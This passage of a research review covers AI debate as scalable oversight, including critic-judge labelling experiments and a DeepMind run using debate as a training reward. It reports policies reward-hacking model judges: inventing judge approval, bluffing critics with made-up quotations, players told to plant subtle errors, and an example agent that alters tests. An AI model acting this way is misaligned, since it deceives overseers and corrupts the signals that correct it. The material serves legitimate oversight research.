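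However, the ensembled and double consultancy baselines only tested an adviser that had trained alone, and neither showed an improvement as the adviser became more persuasive. If the judge had seen both sides' arguments during training, the advisers might have learned to use more evidence without reading each other's speeches. Training them this way would show whether advisers need to respond to each other or only need a judge who can compare them.

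The players always defended assigned answers, so the experiment did not test whether training would lead a model to answer more questions correctly. Michael says in his 2024 talk that this was still the goal.

### What the hidden text contributes

Hiding the story makes the judge depend on the players for facts, which gives debate an easy way to help. Two players with opposite aims will usually quote more of the relevant passages than one, and the judge can rely on the quotations because they are checked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that Khan's judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Overseers of a long proof or a research plan would have no similar tool for verifying the important steps.

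Debate helped judges more consistently on tasks where an article was hidden from them, making all but the weakest judge more accurate than when they answered alone. On tasks without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was more accurate alone, as was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy on the hidden-article tasks but made little difference on the others. When Kenton and colleagues let the judge read the article, it did better than with any adviser or debate.

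Debate also beat assigned consultancy on tasks where everyone had the same information, so this lead did not depend on a hidden text in the same way. But this comparison favours debate most, because the lone adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

A judge that needs help with reasoning may not be able to use the help it gets. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and often the losing debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A reward based on such a verdict would be wrong despite the debater's valid criticism.

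Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, used a judge that was far more capable than the players. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the players were 8-billion-parameter models, and the judge was weaker only in not having read the story. The study therefore shows a better reader of arguments supervising better-informed players, and provides little evidence about a judge that can't follow the arguments at all. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used the same design with newer models, applying debate and consultancy to questions about images that the judge could not see.

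GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. With newer models, the results still depend on the judge's ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) found that on code, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

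## Whether adding a critic gives a weak judge better labels

Researchers can check whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts before training with one. Elasky and colleagues did this without training any models. Stronger models answered problems, weaker models acted as judges and labelled the answers correct or incorrect, and the researchers measured how the labels changed when the judges also read a critique. The judges saw the whole problem and the whole answer, with no hidden story for a critic to quote, so a critic could help only by reasoning better than the judge or by pointing to the right place to look.

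### What the judge reads

The proposer wrote an answer, and the judge labelled it under four protocols.

| Protocol | What the judge reads besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Bare answer ("opening-only consultancy") | The proposer's answer |
| Open consultancy | The answer and the proposer's speeches defending it |
| Single critique ("opening-only debate") | The answer and the critic's first message |
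| Debate | The answer, the critique and rebuttals from both players |

The critic was a second copy of the proposer's model. It reasoned about the proposer's answer, then chose whether to agree or disagree and explained why. In the open debates in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, one player always had to oppose the proposer's answer. Elasky and colleagues dropped that rule at Kenton's suggestion, to make the comparison with open consultancy fairer.

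The study used nearly a thousand code problems from CodeContests+, a set of programming-competition problems with hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A puzzle answer counts as correct only if every cell matches.

### Macro-F1

Because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything, Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages one score for correct answers and another for wrong ones:

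$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

Suppose three judges label the same 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

| | Accepts everything | Flips a coin | Can tell some apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
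| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| $t-f$ | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

Macro-F1 gives the first and third judges different scores, although they are equally accurate. But it also scores the coin flip above the judge that accepts everything, though neither provides any information. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post, apparently Julian Michael, raised this objection. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so debate could score higher just by making the verdicts more balanced.

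They replied with two checks. First, for the larger Qwen pair on code, they calculated the macro-F1 of a random judge that accepted answers as often as the real judge did. Moving from consultancy to debate would raise the random judge's score by about 1 point, while the real judge gained 14. Second, they recalculated the results with Youden's index, $t-f$, which is zero for any random judge. Every advantage they had reported for debate stayed significant.

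### Gains on three pairs and none on two

The table compares debate with open consultancy. The last column is calculated from the judges' error counts and is approximate.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, in points | False positives, as a share of all verdicts | $t-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 0.34 → 0.62 |
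| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.50 → 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 0.26 → 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 0.46 → 0.46 |

On the three pairs that gained, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false negatives changed by less than 3 points. The larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after hearing only the proposer and about 33% after a debate. The logic results are less precise because there were only 120 puzzles, and the 95% intervals for the two logic gains run from about 6 points to well over 20.

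The fall in false positives partly reflects the choice of consultancy as the baseline. On the logic puzzles, hearing the proposer defend its answer helped judges recognise correct grids but also made them accept more wrong ones. With the bare answer, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected correct grids in 21.0% of all its verdicts and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. The figures were 2.5% and 27.7% with consultancy, and 0.8% and 18.5% with debate. Debate therefore improved on the bare answer because this judge rejected far fewer correct grids, even though it accepted slightly more wrong ones.

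Extra text alone does not explain the gains. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judges a second independent consultant on the code problems, the larger judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

### Why accepting a wrong answer usually costs more

Elasky and colleagues care most about false positives because rewarding a bad answer teaches the policy to repeat it, whereas a false negative mostly withholds reward from good work. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard question and only one is correct. If the judge rejects all eight, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the judge accepts only a wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct one gets −0.38.

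False negatives do more harm than this on easier questions. If all eight answers are correct and the judge rejects one, training makes that answer less likely but reinforces the other seven.

In the equation from Rad and colleagues, raising $f$ slows learning as much as lowering $t$ by the same amount, if errors are random. But a single error moves the two rates by different amounts. The larger Qwen proposer was right on 73.7% of the code problems, so one more false positive per 100 verdicts raises $f$ by $1/26.3$, or 0.038, while one more false negative lowers $t$ by $1/73.7$, or 0.014. For a policy that is usually wrong, the false negative would slow learning more.

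Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that false positives do more damage than false negatives even when $t-f$ is the same. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Training does not reward a policy for reproducing whatever made the judge reject a correct answer.

The evidence for a general asymmetry is weaker when the policy cannot exploit the errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on a grid of error rates. The model's best average score on the unit tests was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the two rates swapped. According to the paper, such differences do not establish that avoiding false positives is generally preferable, partly because results vary from run to run.

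Model judges tend to make the more dangerous kind of error. Cai and colleagues note that these judges often give credit to incorrect solutions, while rule-based checkers more often reject correct ones they fail to recognise.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, but this is not always enough to make a critic useful. In all five pairs, the stronger model solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly, yet two of the pairs gained nothing from debate.

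Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. We can call the critic's advantage in classifying answers the *critic–judge gap*.

| Pair | Judge's errors, bare answer | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate | Correct verdicts with the judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
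|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge had made alone. It made only slightly fewer in the smaller Qwen pair, and more in the gpt-oss pair.

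For the last column, Claude Opus reviewed transcripts of the judges' verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done any of its own work, such as tracing the code on an input or rederiving the grid's rule. The two judges that gained nothing from a critic did less of this work when one was present.

One problem, "Construct a tree", shows how a critique can work. A program receives two numbers, $n$ and $s$, and has to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program ruled out totals below $n$, but the true minimum is $2n-1$. When the judge saw only the proposer's answer, it retraced the sample inputs, added one trivial case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived it, tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

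The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler objection. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the program contained no such case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### Checking or repeating

Later figures in the June 2026 revision of Elasky and colleagues' post cast doubt on whether even the successful judges were checking. The figures compare each judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it classified correctly, when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

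| Pair | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The larger Qwen judge, which gained from debate and seemed to check nearly everything, had the biggest drop. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" it. The error rates also fit this explanation, since the judges that gained ended up within three points of their critics.

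Some of the drop must have another cause, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, and the judge would do worse on those anyway. But the figures still weaken the transcript evidence. The transcript rates cover only correct verdicts, and they come from a single model reviewer whose labels no person had checked. They also show only that a judge wrote out some checking, which may not have decided its verdict.

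Other research on model judges shows how this can happen. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges tools to gather their own evidence. In one case, two judges confirmed that a database migration had copied all 200 rows, but the one that had also received a false warning from an "expert" still marked the run as a failure. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about an earlier evaluation shifted the scores given by seven of eight model judges. In a classification test, it changed about 10% of previously correct verdicts to the wrong label it suggested.

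A direct test would be to show the same judge valid and invalid objections from equally confident critics. A judge that checks the objections should change its verdict only for the valid ones. Elasky and colleagues did not run this test.

### Rebuttals and extra rounds

The critic's first message provided all of debate's measurable benefit. On the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. On the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals changed 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections without improving the labels.

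For labelling answers without training, Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that takes less compute, in which one model answers, an independent critic comments once, and the judge decides. They do not extend this suggestion to training, where players could learn to make better use of later rounds.

With a single critique, the proposer also has no chance to answer the critic's mistakes, though the rebuttals here did little to correct them. In one debate about code, the critic traced a correct program wrongly by leaving out an update to a variable. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the trace.

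### Capability, prompts and the critic–judge gap

Five pairs are too few to establish the proposed conditions. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, and neither condition held in the other two. The results therefore cannot show whether a better critic would have helped the gpt-oss judge or whether the judge would have ignored that critic too. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and describe the gap as a good explanation of their results rather than an established law.

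They varied the judge while leaving the debates unchanged. For the larger Qwen pair, they replaced the judge with the 122B model that had played the proposer and critic. They also tried a simpler judge prompt that left out the original instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct an independent check.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain from debate, in points |
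|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9, not significant |

The debate score hardly changed, while the consultancy score rose by nearly 13 points. About half of the original gain came from a prompt that had made the smaller judge reject too many correct answers, so 7.3 points is a better estimate for that pair than 14.0. But the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse under every protocol, partly because that judge began returning verdicts in an unreadable format.

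Comparing the two judges helps separate the effect of the judge's capability from the effect of the gap between critic and judge. The 122B judge gained less from debate than the 35B judge because it could already do most of what the critic did. If debate simply worked better with more capable judges, the 122B judge should have gained more. A judge may still need some minimum ability to use a critique, as Elasky and colleagues suggest, but above that level a better judge gains less from the same critic.

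Every judge also came from the same developer as its critic. If related models make similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, the critic will miss some of the same errors as the judge. One commenter suggested pairing models from different families. Elasky and colleagues agreed that shared blind spots were probably the bigger effect and planned to test this.

### Faulty answer keys and the mathematics results

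In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from an earlier form of debate. This form of debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either method. On one set of coding tasks, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% with the answer alone.

They later traced that result to mistakes in the benchmark. Errors in the answer key limit how accurately an experiment with hidden answers can measure a judge, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. In one task, the instructions said to include both the first and last day of a range, but the test expected one day fewer. Programs that followed the instructions failed, and the judge's reasonable approval of them counted as a false positive.

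For similar reasons, Elasky and colleagues at first avoided mathematics problems marked only on the final answer. In pilot debates, models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps, so a critic could find a real flaw in the reasoning and still be wrong about the answer. Models also reached right answers this way on olympiad problems from the previous few months, so memorisation was unlikely to explain it.

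Their June revision nevertheless added three mathematics pairs, using olympiad problems with final answers. The table gives macro-F1 under each protocol.

| Pair | Bare answer | Open consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

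Elasky and colleagues count the first two as gains, for a total of five of eight pairs. But all three judges had done worse with consultancy than with the bare answer, because the proposer's speeches persuaded them to accept wrong solutions. Compared with the bare answer, debate helped only the larger Qwen judge. It made no real difference to the gpt-oss judge and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's score by 5 points.

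Macro-F1 also makes the mathematics gains look large. Debate raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 15.5 points over consultancy, but its accuracy by only 2.5 points. On the logic puzzles, both judges became about 11 points more accurate.

The gpt-oss pair did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics but not in code, so a result on one task does not show whether a pair of models suits debate on other tasks. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the pair on a small labelled sample of the intended task, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For a task without known answers, someone would first have to produce those labels.

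### A debate or a scaffolded grader

The commenter, possibly Michael, also objected that a setup whose critic can agree with the proposer sounded like "a scaffolded grader" (a judge with another model's help) rather than adversarial debate. He argued that scalable oversight needs tests in which the players really oppose each other.

When a critic is free to agree with an answer, its response reveals its own opinion, and a judge can improve by copying that opinion without understanding the reasons. If the critic must attack every answer, its disagreement carries no information. A judge that copied it would reject everything and have a $t-f$ of zero, so it would have to assess the arguments to gain anything. The successful judges may have been copying, so their results are weak evidence of how they would handle a critic with an assigned side.

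The experiment also used critics that had not been trained to win, so their stated opinions were probably sincere. Training could make critics less sincere if misleading the judge earned them more reward. A judge that deferred to them would then pass their errors into the proposer's reward.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol was not adversarial. They had chosen it for a fair comparison with open consultancy, and said they wanted to use reinforcement learning to test both this protocol and zero-sum debate, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their proposed reward scheme for the non-adversarial protocol, players who disagree compete for reward as in ordinary debate, while players who agree receive nothing if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong. Without an answer key, the penalty would depend on the judge detecting the mistake, and a judge that usually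 accepts answers the players agree on would rarely impose it.

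## Debate as the reward in a full training run at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the kind of test that Elasky and colleagues had called for, in which reinforcement learning trains the players to win a judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues had only prompted their models in their 2024 study. This time, they wanted to know whether a critic can stop a policy from learning to fool its judge over a long training run.

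### Players, judge and rewards

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning for this task. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge answered 66.7% of the validation questions correctly. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and passed it early in training. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing because they expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next.

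The questions came from a proprietary set of competition problems similar to AIME, split equally between training and validation. Of the main runs, only the RLVR run used the answer key as a reward.

| Set-up | What determines the reward | Who trains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | The judge reads the proposer's solution | Proposer |
| Debate | The judge reads the solution and one critique | Proposer and critic |
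| Debate with rebuttal | The judge reads the solution, the critique and the proposer's reply | Proposer and critic |
| RLVR | A program compares the final answer with the key | Proposer |

Each player reasons before writing, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning. The judge has to decide whether the proposer's final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the steps. It votes eight times independently. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, $r$, and the critic receives $1-r$. If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

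Averaging votes makes the reward less random. If the judge would accept a solution 75% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single vote and 0.15 for the average of eight. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, because all eight votes come from the same judge.

Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Players who exceeded the limit received a penalty proportional to the excess. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or to anyone's private reasoning.

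One set of weights played both roles, with different prompts. To train it, Kenton and colleagues started from a random turn of the game:

1. The program picks one turn, such as the critique.
2. The policy plays the turns before it once, which fixes what the player at the chosen turn will see.
3. At the chosen turn, the policy writes several alternatives, and the game continues from each of them to a verdict.
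4. Only the alternatives written at the chosen turn update the weights.

Each critique is therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution. When the program picks the first turn, the policy writes several solutions to one problem, and each solution gets its own critique. About half of each batch trains the proposer, and the other half trains the critic.

Only the proposer's first answer matters at deployment, so the method can work even if the critic is dishonest. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and they accept that the critic may lie. Suppose the judge alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and a critic that attacks every solution reduces these rates to 60% and 20%. The judge now rejects many more correct solutions, but $t-f$ has risen from 0.3 to 0.4, so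 the proposer has a stronger incentive to be right.

### Reward and accuracy with and without a critic

Under the plain judge, the reward on validation questions kept rising. Accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily, which suggests reward hacking. According to the blog post, the same thing happened in every set-up where the team trained a single policy on a model judge's verdicts.

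With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's MCC held for much longer. Answer accuracy climbed more slowly, then stayed near its peak. Answer accuracy and the judge's performance don't always move together. In another group's smaller debate experiment, answers improved while the judge got worse.

| Reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
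| Plain judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With the plain judge as the floor and RLVR as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx45\%.$$

This figure is imprecise because the whole gap is less than five points. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two peaks were unchanged, debate would have recovered 23% of the gap. If instead the RLVR peak alone were at the lower end of its interval, the figure would be 66%. There was only one RLVR run, so nobody knows how much its peak would change in a second one.

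Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the plain judge's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. They sampled several solutions to each question and treated them as independent, although solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together depending on its difficulty. The intervals in the table are too narrow for the same reason.

The way the researchers located the peaks may also favour debate a little. They used the answer key to find each run's best stretch of training, then reported accuracy from that same stretch, which tends to select readings that are high by chance. Debate stayed near its peak for longer than the plain judge did, so it had more chances to produce such a reading.

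### Stopping without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. The plain judge's 72.6% comes from a checkpoint that can be identified only with an answer key, and a developer without one would probably train past it. Training too long with debate reduced accuracy only slightly, so debate's lead was wider late in training than at the peaks.

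A small labelled sample can help with stopping, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues, but only where somebody can produce reliable labels.

Part of the stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of that used with the plain judge and trained the proposer on only half of each batch. At this slower pace, the proposer takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses as well as to learn mathematics. They do not report a plain-judge run at the lower rate, which would have separated the effect of the critic from that of slower training.

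Another of their tests suggests that pace is not the whole explanation. In self-play, a steady win rate can mean that the players have stopped learning or that both are improving equally fast. To tell these apart, the researchers matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training, up to 5% of the run apart. Against the same opponent, later proposers did better until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and old strategies didn't appear to return and beat new ones. Accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through. The proposer had apparently stopped finding better ways to win long before the run ended, although comparing such close checkpoints could miss slow changes.

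### What the players learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write with great authority, rely on mathematical shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also learned to insert commentary that read as though the judge or an opponent had already approved the solution. About 90% of solutions contained this impersonation by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The solution prompt may have contributed, since it tells the proposer about the judge and an opponent named Bob. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them.

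One problem from late in a plain-judge run shows how this worked. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch, and counted the subsets of the other seven that might still be on the pile, which gives $2^7=128$. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of $k+1$ places in the order or be absent from it, and the correct total is

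$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom7k(k+2)=704.$$

The proposer followed its mistake with a long passage of invented approval. The judge restated the argument, called it sound and accepted 128.

In debate, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the other habits did not appear late in training. The critic often conceded at first but rarely later. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won it a vote or two but seldom a majority.

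Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions and report only errors that changed the answer, or to make the strongest possible case against the solution. Training led to the same behaviour with both prompts because the critic's reward depended only on the votes it won.

A brief critique could still be decisive. In one run with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to minimise $E(8-E)$, where $E$ is the sum of three positive numbers that have a product of 1 and meet one further condition. The proposer showed that $E$ must be at least about 3.62, then calculated its answer as if $E$ could equal that bound. The critic objected that the bound could not be reached, and the judge worked through the objection and agreed. At the bound, the three numbers would all have to be equal, so each would be 1 and their sum would be 3, which is below the bound.

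### A weaker judge and a third turn

A judge that cannot solve the problems itself should depend more on what the players tell it. To test this, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words.

The proposer then hacked the plain judge very quickly. Adding one critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest with the plain judge and highest with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as debate had under the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, however, a rebuttal added nothing, much as Elasky and colleagues had found without training.

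MCC began lower with the weakened judge and a rebuttal than with the normal judge and a single critique, but it fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for maintaining accuracy. The equation from Rad and colleagues is consistent with this, since a smaller but still positive $t-f$ only slows learning.

It is less clear how a judge's ability affects the speed of hacking in general. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) compares 12 pairings of judge and policy. Hacking tended to settle at a lower level when the judge was more skilled at the start (rank correlation −0.69). The start of hacking had no clear relation to the judge's skill or to the capability gap between judge and policy, but 12 pairings are too few to rule out either relation.

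Kenton and colleagues thought the answers in these runs were better than the arguments. The critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it used emphatic formatting and made accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the proposer's first solutions improved. In one of these debates, the critic urged the judge to scrutinise a derivative without naming any error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it established, and the judge accepted the correct solution.

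### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues kept the rewards the same but instructed the players to work against the purpose of the training. They told the proposer to solve each problem in private, then write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. In one run with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones.

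Accuracy started far lower than with ordinary prompts, but in each set-up training raised it to about the same peak. Late in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this was the easier way to win, since a hidden mistake has to get past the judge every time.

With the plain judge, the proposer learned to ignore its prompt over about the first 20% of training, then began hacking. When the judge was also weak, hacking developed more slowly than with the ordinary prompt, possibly because rewards were already high by then, leaving less to gain. The judge's verdicts were again more accurate with debate.

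In the run where both models were prompted to mislead, the critic, unlike the proposer, continued to do so until the end of training. The judge kept believing the errors it invented, which lowered the judge's MCC. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in debate with ordinary prompts, which supports the argument that a dishonest critic can be tolerable, at least on these problems.

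A prompt is a mild test of misalignment, because the reward contradicted it from the first step and the policy had no prior tendency to favour wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues did not test policies that had learned deceptive behaviour in earlier training, which they left for future work.

### Habits that carry over to new questions

Under RLVR, the policy earned much more reward on its training questions than on validation questions. The gap was much smaller with a model judge, with or without a critic. A small gap means that what the policy learned also works on new questions. This is usually good, but part of what the policy learned under a judge was how to persuade.

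Kenton and colleagues then repeated the RLVR and plain-judge runs with only 20% of the training questions. Both learned faster on those questions and did worse on new ones, but the gap between training and validation reward grew a lot under RLVR and only slightly under the judge. They conclude that learning to convince and hack a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems. One plausible reason, which they have not tested, is that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of problem.

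This kind of hacking also raises the reward on held-out questions, so a developer who relies on that reward to detect problems would miss it. Because the hacking carries over to new questions, a few exploitable questions in a large training set might be enough to teach the policy a habit that it then uses everywhere.

That possibility is the main reason the team expects debate to help with alignment. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that earns reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. If training rewards such behaviour often enough, the agent may start to act as though the ends justify the means in other situations too. They hope a critic would catch such behaviour before it earns any reward. The study measured accuracy and the judge's verdicts, so it provides no direct evidence about wider effects on behaviour.

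### Alternatives that did worse

Kenton and colleagues tried two less compute-intensive ways to help the judge, both without a critic. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one harder to believe. This happened because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

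The design contributes to this. If each solution had an independent 70% chance of being right, both would be right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%. In those 58% of pairs, the judge must still choose a winner, but cannot do so based on which final answer is correct. The real share is probably higher, since two solutions to the same problem tend to be both right or both wrong. This was a preliminary experiment with no separate validation set, although Kenton and colleagues compared it with a plain-judge run that used the same data and a matching number of votes.

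The other attempt was *step-by-step formatting*, which required the proposer to break its solution into short numbered steps so the judge could check each one separately. Accuracy peaked lower than with the plain judge and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format used up some of the effort that would have gone into the mathematics.

In preliminary runs, allowing draws in the debate or using a critic that did not train along with the proposer also gave results similar to or worse than those of the plain judge.

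### Training a critic on true answers

In the main runs, the critic's reward levelled off early. It might have reached the limit of what it could detect, or it might have detected errors without being able to convince the judge of them. To find out, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key, under two different rewards:

- For *judging*, the critic earned reward when its own assessment of a solution was right.
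- For *convincing*, it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading what the critic wrote.

Unlike the critic in a debate, these critics had to support correct solutions as well as oppose wrong ones.

The judging critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new questions, so the policy could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The convincing critic improved too, but slowly. The difficulty therefore seems to lie largely between the critic and the judge. The comparison is loose, though, because the convincing critic had to learn both to recognise errors and to explain them, and from a less direct signal.

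Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy. If a good critique raises the chance of a correct vote from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.10 to the expected average of eight votes. That average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a poor critique will often score higher than a good one. The transcripts contain examples of such noise. In one of the early misalignment runs, the judge was checking a wrong answer of 1,024 and wrote that 1,024 was the known correct answer. It then found an error in its own arithmetic and rejected the solution.

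The judge may also have changed its answer too rarely. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers some support for this, since its weaker AI judges stuck with wrong judgments after a debate. The weakened Flash Lite judge, however, was too easily swayed. Perhaps a judge that works through a problem at length keeps its own answer, while one that can't do so sides with whichever debater sounds most confident. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Google DeepMind judges.

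The rule that only the final answer counts makes the critic's job even harder, because a real flaw in the reasoning does not prove the answer wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

If true criticism persuades the judge only slowly, it will also be easier for critics in ordinary debate to exploit the judge's blind spots than to get better at explaining real errors. Kenton and colleagues think this limits how well debate can work. They do not know why accuracy levelled off below RLVR's, but this may be part of the reason.

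### Word limits, cost and scope

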